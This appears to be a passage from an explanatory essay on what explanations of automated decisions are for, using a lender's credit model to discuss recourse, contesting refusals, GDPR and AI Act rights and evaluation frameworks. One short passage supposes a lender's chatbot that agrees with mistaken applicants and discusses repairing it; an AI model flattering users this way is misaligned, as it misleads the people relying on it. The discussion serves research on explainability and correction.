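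A lender could run the missing experiment cheaply, because it already writes to everyone it refuses. It would randomly assign applicants to receive either the usual list of reasons or that list plus recourse advice, then count how many in each group have a loan a year later. Guo and colleagues call this difference the behavioural value of the explanation. If 20% of people succeed with the usual letter and 25% with the advice, the lender would need about 1,090 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the earlier formula for comparing two percentages.

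A test of the advice would have to count everyone who received a letter, including those who never applied again. If the advice discouraged people with little chance, the approval rate among those who reapplied would rise even if no more people got loans. The lender should also follow the new loans until it knows who repaid. More approvals followed by more defaults would suggest that the advice had helped people raise their scores without making them better able to repay.

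## How can a person contest a decision or have it corrected?

Recourse advice describes what the applicant should change about her own situation. But if her file lists a late payment that never happened, the lender should make the change, and she needs to contest the decision instead.

Suppose her bank recorded the late payment by accident. Removing it raises her score from −1.3 to −0.5, so the lender still refuses her. But she now needs to pay off only 5 of her debt, instead of 13, to be approved. If the lender ignored every complaint that wouldn't reverse a decision, she would have to pay off an extra 8 because of the bank's mistake.

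Advice on how much debt to pay off wouldn't reveal this error. A feature attribution might, unless it compares her with someone who also has one late payment. She mainly needs a copy of the data the lender used, which the lender can provide without any explanation method.

### Four grounds for a dispute

Davis and colleagues name three reasons a model's decision may be wrong: incorrect data, biased data and bad inference. A decision can also follow a rule that the law forbids, even if the data are accurate and the rule predicts loan repayment well.

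| Ground | Example at the lender | What the applicant needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | Her file shows a late payment that never happened | What data the lender used about her, and where they came from |
| Biased data | The old loans date from years when a factory was shut, so the model refuses everyone from that district | How the model treats the district, and how people there repay now |
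| Bad inference | She did pay late, but only because her bank's computers failed | Which facts counted against her, and how to add others |
| Unlawful rule | The model takes points off for being a woman | Whether the model uses sex, or something closely linked to it |

If the data are wrong or the inference is bad, the applicant can often make her case from her own file and a letter from her bank. Biased data and unlawful rules are much harder to prove, because her file contains nothing about other people. She would need to know how the model treats similar applicants from other districts, or men with the same finances.

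The ground for contesting a decision also affects how much the lender has to correct. In the earlier example of two scoring models, the one that uses postcodes refuses all 100 borrowers from the factory's district, although 80 of them would repay once the factory reopens. If one of the 80 appeals and a loan officer overrules the model, the lender still wrongly refuses the other 79 unless it also repairs the model.

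Amarasinghe and colleagues treat disputes over inaccurate data as part of recourse, but they too distinguish the two goals. For a dispute, they want the reasons given in terms the affected person understands.

### Can people tell why a decision was wrong?

To test explanations for this use, Davis and colleagues propose showing people an overview of a model's training examples and a series of its wrong outputs. Participants say why the model went wrong or how to correct it, for example by adding training examples of unusual cases or removing misleading ones. They also judge the changes a person would have to make to get a better decision. It is reasonable to expect a borrower to pay off debt, but a model that would require her to change her race or gender is biased. A control group sees the training data without the explanations.

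This is only a proposal, and it suits developers and auditors better than the people affected by decisions, who never see the training data. Every output in the test is wrong, so participants don't have to work out which decisions are worth disputing. Davis and colleagues suggest scoring people partly on how well they predict the model's output for altered inputs, but someone can predict these outputs well without recognising that an input is false.

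The lender could run a test closer to an applicant's situation. It would take 100 old refusals, add errors to 20 of them, and give each participant the true facts about one applicant along with a refusal letter. Only some of the letters would include an explanation. Suppose that without explanations, participants dispute 5 of the wrong refusals and 10 of the correct ones, and with explanations, they dispute 12 of the wrong refusals and 24 of the correct ones. The reviewer would see 7 more errors but would have to read 36 appeals instead of 15, and two thirds would still be unjustified.

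Experiments on fairness have mostly asked people to judge decisions about somebody else. In 2019 Dodge and others showed more than 160 crowd workers four kinds of explanation for a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. People judged some kinds of explanation less fair than others. Problems with the whole model and unfair treatment in a single case also seemed to require different kinds of explanation. A company could therefore choose explanations that make its model look fair.

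In 2024 Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl tested whether explanations help people correct unfair recommendations. Participants matched short biographies to occupations with the help of an AI, whose explanations highlighted words in the biographies. They overruled stereotyped recommendations more often when the highlighted words were obviously linked to gender, but tended to accept stereotyped mistakes when the words seemed relevant to the job. The explanations didn't help them distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones.

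This is a serious problem for anyone contesting a decision, because a model can be unfair without using an obviously unfair feature. A loan officer would object to an explanation that attributed a decision to the applicant's sex but might accept one that attributed it to part-time work, even if the model penalised part-time work mainly because more women do it. Deliberate deception, like that of the dishonest seller described earlier, makes the problem worse.

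### Do appeals make people feel better treated?

Giving people a way to appeal doesn't necessarily make them see a decision as fairer. In 2020 Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios ran a large online experiment on decisions to remove content from social media, comparing several kinds of appeal with no appeal. None of the appeals made people see the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control.

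People also used their appeals to raise issues that a review of one case can't settle. Some objected to moderating the content at all, to automating the decisions, or to the system's inconsistency. Similarly, one of the lender's applicants might argue that nobody should be denied a loan over one late payment, and a reviewer who only checks whether the payment was late can't address that objection.

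The experiment measured perceptions, so it doesn't show whether appeals correct mistakes. How frustrating or pleasant people find an appeal procedure may not match how many wrong refusals it reverses. Davis and colleagues give the same reason for not judging explanations by trust.

### What European law requires a company to explain

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives people access to their data and,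 for these automated decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The law didn't define "meaningful" in detail. The leading judgment on this question is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

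An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive the personal data used, the formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year.

The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and easy to understand. However complex its model is, the company must explain the process so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It must also explain any difference between the result it gave CK and the one that led to her being refused.

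The Court added that, for a credit profile, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, so it might not reveal a false entry in someone's file. The Court addresses that problem through the general right of access, which lets people check their data, so the explanation of the logic needn't serve that purpose too.

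A counterfactual reveals an unlawful rule only if it changes the feature the rule depends on. A lender could truthfully tell a woman that she would have got the loan if her debt had been 13 lower, without telling her that she would also have got it if she were a man. She would learn about the rule only if the lender also had to report whether the decision would change if her sex were different.

### Trade secrets

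Dun & Bradstreet argued that it did not have to tell CK more because doing so would reveal a trade secret. Austrian law supported this argument, because it generally denied people access when that access would reveal a company's trade secrets.

The Court rejected that general exclusion. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court, rather than the company, then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An authority that can inspect the real model is also better able than the applicant to notice when an explanation misdescribes it.

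The case also shows how slowly these rights can work. In October 2019, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by not giving CK meaningful information. The decision became final, but the city authority responsible for enforcing it refused to act, saying the company had done enough, although it had provided nothing new. The judgment clarifying what the company had to tell her came in February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian decision.

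### When a person makes the final decision

The GDPR's right to contest covers decisions made solely by automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each one. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it. The GDPR's protections for automated decisions can therefore still apply when a loan officer signs a refusal, but they may not if the officer really uses their own judgment.

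The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. Under *Article 86* (European Commission, text as of 27 July 2026), people can ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision needn't be fully automated, so the right can cover one that an officer makes after considering a score.

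AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues in an opinion piece that the right to an explanation under Article 86 may have limited practical effect, because it covers only certain high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR. The overlap is real, since Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The more important limitation is that Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation but not to a review of the decision.

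The starting date is not entirely clear because the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law known as the AI Omnibus. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026, but the requirements for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III moved to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI for credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

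The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, postpones the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it still took effect in August 2026 as planned. But the postponed sections include the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk. A refused applicant could argue that the lender's model is already on the list in Annex III. The lender could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The text doesn't clearly settle which of them is right.

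For most high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules begin, the amended Act applies to operators only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this would exempt a lender that keeps using its current model from Article 86 too. The exemption could then depend on whether retraining the model on new loans counts as a significant design change.

People may also not know that a high-risk system was used in a decision about them, and so not know to ask about it. A separate rule requires organisations to tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. This duty is also in the postponed part of the Act, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists it as having a grace period.

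### Credit refusals in the United States

US law addresses the problem through rules on credit rather than rules on automation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. Under the regulation that implements the Act, a lender can't just say that an applicant's score was too low.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in guidance that lenders can't avoid this duty to give specific reasons by using an algorithm too complex to explain. An agency can withdraw its guidance, but that wouldn't remove the duty, which is in the Act.

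If the mistake comes from a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets the applicant get a free copy of the report after a refusal and dispute its contents. The reporting agency must normally investigate within 30 days. But the lender doesn't have to reconsider once the false late payment is removed. The applicant may have to apply again, and with her corrected score of −0.5 the lender would still refuse her unless she had also paid off some debt.

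California has gone further on review with its privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions, which took effect in January 2026. Businesses already using the technology have until January 2027 to comply with the main duties. The rules cover important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans, when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. People can ask how a business used the technology in their case, and they can generally opt out of automated decisions. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

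These rules may do little for the refused applicant in the example, because California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by a federal law on financial institutions. They matter more to someone turned down by an employer or landlord.

### Are reasons any use without a reviewer?

One objection to rights to explanation is that knowing why a lender refused a loan doesn't change the refusal. CK couldn't make the company explain itself even after an Austrian court decided in her favour, and a perfect explanation would only have helped her argue for the contract.

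The usual argument for explanation is that people can't argue effectively against a decision they don't understand. The Court of Justice of the European Union relies on this argument in CK's case. It holds that the main purpose of giving people information about a decision is to let them express their view and contest it, and that those rights can't fully protect people who don't know the reasons. Austria's social affairs ministry similarly says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action (Sozialministerium, 2025).

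Both sides are partly right, because a successful appeal requires several steps:

corrected decisions = wrong refusals × share noticed × share of those appealed × share of those reversed

Suppose the lender wrongly refuses 200 people, and half of those who notice the mistake appeal. The table uses invented numbers to compare the results with and without reasons, and with two kinds of reviewer.

| Reasons given? | Reviewer reverses | Notice the mistake | Appeal | Get the refusal reversed |
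|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 60% of wrong refusals | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Yes | 60% of wrong refusals | 80 | 40 | 24 |
| Yes | 5% of wrong refusals | 80 | 40 | 2 |

With a good reviewer, giving people reasons quadruples the number of corrected decisions. But if the reviewer nearly always confirms the score, giving reasons leads to almost no corrections, and people would do better with a good reviewer and no reasons. If the reviewer could never change a decision, the last column would be 0 however good the explanations were.

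So the law should specify what a reviewer must be able to do. The GDPR itself requires only "human intervention", but official guidelines add that the reviewer needs the authority and ability to change the decision. Under California's rules, one condition for an appeal is that the reviewer has the authority to overturn the decision. Authority alone may not be enough, because reviewers, like loan officers, can rely too heavily on a score. Here too, the lender could have reviewers reach a view before they see the score.

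In ordinary human-machine teaming, the explanation itself adds no new information for Guo and colleagues' ideal reasoner. Appeals have an important advantage because the explanation can show an applicant what new evidence to look for. If she learns that a late payment counted against her, she can send a letter from her bank with information that neither the model nor the loan officer had.

This works less well for biased data and unlawful rules, because one applicant can't gather evidence about everyone else. The amended AI Act (EUR-Lex) lets authorities that enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, obtain documentation about AI systems through the regulators that supervise them. An authority could then investigate how the lender's model treats men and women without waiting for an applicant to prove her case.

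The lender can also use appeals to find faults in its model. If reviewers reverse 30 refusals in a year and 20 of those applicants live in the same district, a developer should check whether the model relies on the postcode. She would also need to review refused applicants there who didn't appeal, because the reversed cases don't show how many others the model wrongly refused.

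## Can one explanation serve several uses, and are these five the right ones?

The developer, the loan officer and the refused applicant may all ask about the same score of −1.3, but each needs different information to act on it.

| Use | Who asks | What they need to know | How to score success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Developers | What the model relies on, and where that goes wrong | Faults correctly identified, and false alarms |
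| Model selection | Developers, end users | How the models will differ on future cases | How often people choose the model that does better on new data |
| Understanding | Developers, end users, affected persons | How the output changes with the input | Accuracy in predicting new outputs, and time taken to learn |
| Teaming | End users | When this output is likely to be wrong | Accuracy of final decisions, compared with people who see only the output |
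| Recourse | Affected persons | Which feasible changes would lead to a better decision | Share of people who later get one |
| Contestation | Affected persons | Which data and rules the decision used | Wrong decisions reversed, and correct ones disputed |

The scores for the first four uses largely follow the tests that Davis and colleagues propose. The scores in the last two rows are instead based on the decision an applicant ends up with, which is what she cares about.

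### One explanation for everybody

The lender's attributions are useful to a developer, who would notice at once if an absurd feature had a large one. But the applicant can't use them to decide what to do, because a contribution of −1.0 doesn't show that she must pay off 13 of her debt.

If the lender publishes its whole formula instead, she can calculate every combination of income and debt that would bring her score to 0, and see how many points a wrongly recorded late payment would take off her score. That one explanation serves debugging, recourse and part of contestation.

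But everyone else can read the formula too, which makes it easier to game. A broker could give hundreds of clients the same tip on hiding debts. The formula might also make loan officers worse at their job. In the apartment experiments described earlier, people who could see the model's formula did less to correct its worst mistake. And if the model were a large neural network, the lender would have no readable formula to publish.

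The alternative is a separate explanation for each group, as *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) recommends for large language models. This also has a drawback, because the explanations may seem to contradict each other. Suppose the officer's screen compares the applicant with the average applicant, while her letter compares her with someone who has the same income, so her income counts against her only on the screen. If she appeals, she and the officer will disagree about whether her income counted against her, even though both explanations are correct. The lender can avoid this by using the same comparison in both explanations, or at least by stating which comparison each one uses.

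### Matching the explanation to the situation

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowd workers who owned financial investments about which qualities an explanation needs in different situations. Each participant rated the importance of 12 qualities on a five-point scale. The table gives the combined averages for four of the qualities in three situations.

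| Quality | Assessing what an AI can do | Making a decision with it | Auditing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the model | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Complete | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Easy to understand | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Shows how certain the model is | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |

Completeness matters much more to an auditor than to someone making a single decision, and ease of understanding matters less. This fits the lender's case, where the full formula would suit an auditor better than a busy loan officer. The experts' ratings didn't differ significantly between five applications, which included loans and medical diagnosis. But with only about seven experts per application, the survey could easily have missed a difference. The survey also recorded only opinions, and people are often wrong about which explanations help them.

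Liao and colleagues suggest using such ratings as weights. A researcher scores an explanation on each quality, multiplies each score by its rating and adds up the results. Suppose we score two explanations from 0 to 1 on the four qualities in the table:

| Explanation | Faithful | Complete | Easy | Shows certainty | Total for decisions | Total for auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past applicants | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
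| The full formula | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 9.6 | 10.8 |

The past applicants score higher for decisions and the formula scores higher for auditing, which seems sensible. But a weighted sum lets other strengths make up for a disqualifying flaw. An explanation that scored 0 for faithfulness and 1 for everything else would total 11.9 for auditing, more than either of them, although an auditor should reject it. Anyone using this method should therefore first set a minimum score for each quality the use requires.

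### Other lists of uses

Davis and colleagues' list is one of many. They cite a 2018 survey by Adadi and Berrada, which gives four reasons for explanations: to justify, control, improve and discover. These are purposes rather than tasks, so they are harder to turn into experiments. "To improve" could mean finding a fault in a model or choosing a better one, and a researcher would have to test the two differently.

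*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) sorts eight goals for explainable AI by type of user. Novices want to understand a system, know when to rely on it, check it for bias and see which of their personal data it uses. Data experts want to inspect models, and to tune and choose between them. AI experts want to interpret models and debug them. The survey's separate list of ways to measure success includes people's mental models and how well people and AI perform a task together. Davis and colleagues treat both as uses.

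Amarasinghe and colleagues base their list on more than a hundred projects in public policy. It doesn't include model selection, but it has two uses that Davis and colleagues don't list separately. One is persuading officials to adopt a model. The other is choosing an intervention, which means deciding how to help someone after the model has flagged them. A student at risk of not finishing school might be struggling with one course, being bullied or unable to get to class, and each problem needs a different response.

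The table matches the lists roughly, including the six situations in Liao and colleagues' survey.

| Davis and colleagues | Mohseni and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Inspection, debugging | Debugging | Model improvement |
| Model selection | Tuning and selection | None | None |
| Understanding | Transparency, interpretability | None | Capability assessment, learning about a subject |
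| Teaming | Trust and reliance | Whether to intervene | Decision support |
| Recourse and contestation | None | Recourse, including appeals | None |
| No close match | Bias, privacy | Adoption, choosing an intervention | Auditing, adjusting the system |

In 2020, Amarasinghe and colleagues also rated how well existing methods served each of their five uses. Three stars required a well-designed study showing that users achieved better outcomes, and no method got three stars for any use. Debugging and recourse got two stars, which meant there was some evidence but no such study. The other three uses got one.

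Their demanding standard required a real policy problem, real data and the people who would actually use the explanations. They discounted a large experiment on property prices partly because it was unclear what decision the valuations would inform. The ratings describe the field as it was in 2020, before many of the experiments covered here.

### Lists for language models

Recent lists for language models are mostly organized by audience. *Triadic Fusion* distinguishes developers, domain experts such as doctors, and members of society such as patients. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025) suggests counterfactuals and attributions for developers, and everyday language and analogies for patients. It also says that patients need reassurance. Aiming for reassurance raises the same problem as measuring trust, because an explanation can reassure a patient just as well when the diagnosis is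 wrong. A sign that she should get a second opinion may be more useful to her.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, come closest to Davis and colleagues' position. They argue that researchers should judge interpretability work by the decisions people would not have made without it. Their table of audiences includes developers, the engineers who deploy models, experts in a field, end users, and policymakers and auditors, but not the people affected by a model's decisions. They mention recourse only as the subject of a neighbouring field. This omission matters because the refused applicant would still need advice if the lender replaced its formula with a language model.

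They also include changing a model from the inside, a use that hardly arises with the lender's formula. Suppose a developer finds the internal feature that makes the lender's chatbot agree with mistaken applicants, and weakens it. This counts as debugging if debugging includes repair, but it has to be scored differently. She needs to measure how often the chatbot still agrees with mistaken applicants, whether its other answers got worse, and whether instructing it to correct people would have worked as well. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark, AxBench, in which prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did.

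### Where the five overlap

Model selection and debugging can share an explanation, but they need separate tests, because finding a fault in a model doesn't settle which model to use. In the earlier example, the lender prefers version A because version B relies on the postcode, which is a fault. A third version might also rely on the postcode but still be right about more future loans than version A. A developer who reported that fault and rejected the third version would have succeeded at debugging but failed at selection.

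Adoption is easier to fit into the five uses, because an official who decides whether to use a model at all can be right or wrong. We can treat that decision as model selection in which one option is to carry on without the model. Davis and colleagues have good reason not to count winning acceptance as a use, since a designer can win it for a bad model. Researchers would instead score officials on whether they adopt the models that improve results and reject those that don't. Officials would still need explanations in their own terms. In Amarasinghe and colleagues' example, a senior police officer can understand "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years" but not a statistical summary of arrest data.

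### What the five leave out

The five uses most clearly leave out regulators and outside auditors. Like developers, auditors want to know whether a model works as it should. But a developer who finds one serious fault has done something useful even if she misses another, whereas an auditor who approves a lender's model is claiming that it has no unlawful rule, and the lender may have an interest in hiding one. Martens and colleagues note that the groups who use explanations have partly competing interests. Orgad and colleagues consider it a largely unsolved problem to verify that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, even when its internal numbers are public. A test for this use should therefore include both sound and faulty models, and count how many of each the auditors approve.

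The five use cases also leave out choosing an intervention, although it resembles teaming. Davis and colleagues' main test for teaming measures whether people correctly accept or reject the model's output. A school counsellor could pass that test by recognising every student at risk and still offer all of them the wrong help. Attributions may even mislead her. If a student's absences raise the risk score, she might set up attendance checks even though the student is staying away because of bullying. She needs to know the cause of the problem, but the attributions may show only a sign of it.

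People also want to give a model better inputs. Kim and colleagues found that some users of the bird app already tried to do this, for example by choosing photographs taken from the side or increasing the contrast. One participant asked whether a heatmap would make anyone take a different photo. As in recourse, the user changes the input to change the output, but a birdwatcher wants the right answer rather than a particular one. A counterfactual search for the smallest edit that changes "sparrow" to "eagle" would not help her identify the bird.

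The list includes scientific discovery only as the second question under understanding. It deserves its own entry because someone can predict a model's outputs perfectly and still learn something false from the model, as the pneumonia example showed.

### Is understanding a use or a means?

Davis and colleagues separate understanding from debugging and selection because, they say, understanding concerns the general relationship between inputs and outputs rather than specific decisions. This distinction is weak, because in one of their own debugging tasks people are asked to describe a model's shortcut, which is also a general relationship between inputs and outputs.

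A stronger reason to treat understanding as a means is that people need some understanding for every other use, but it doesn't guarantee success in any of them, as the apartment experiments showed. If the lender wants better decisions from its officers, it should measure their decisions. Suresh and others took a similar view in a framework published in 2021. As Liao and colleagues describe it, understanding a model is a long-term goal, while debugging it or contesting its decisions is an immediate objective.

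However, people often need to understand a model before they know how they will use that knowledge. Someone who may want a loan in two years has no decision to contest yet, but she can plan better if she can predict how the lender's model will treat her. Researchers are in a similar position. Orgad and colleagues discuss David Bau's argument for curiosity-driven research, which is that nobody can yet tell which techniques will turn out to be useful. As a supporting example, they cite the discovery of induction heads, components that help some language models pick up patterns from the text in front of them. This discovery later influenced the design of Mamba, a different kind of model.

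Testing whether people understand a model also helps explain why an explanation fails in another use. Suppose the lender's attributions don't improve its officers' decisions. If the officers can't predict the model's outputs either, the lender should try a clearer explanation. If they predict them well, a clearer explanation probably won't help, and they may need other information, such as how often the model is wrong about similar applicants.

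*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, accepts both kinds of test. It treats correct predictions of a network's behaviour as evidence that an explanation of the network is right, but sets a higher standard for claims of usefulness, which require fair comparisons with other methods on real tasks. Understanding can therefore stay on the list of uses for people who want to predict the model's behaviour. For people with a further aim, better predictions are a reason to test whether the explanation also serves that aim. The lender, for example, would still have to find out whether its officers make better decisions.
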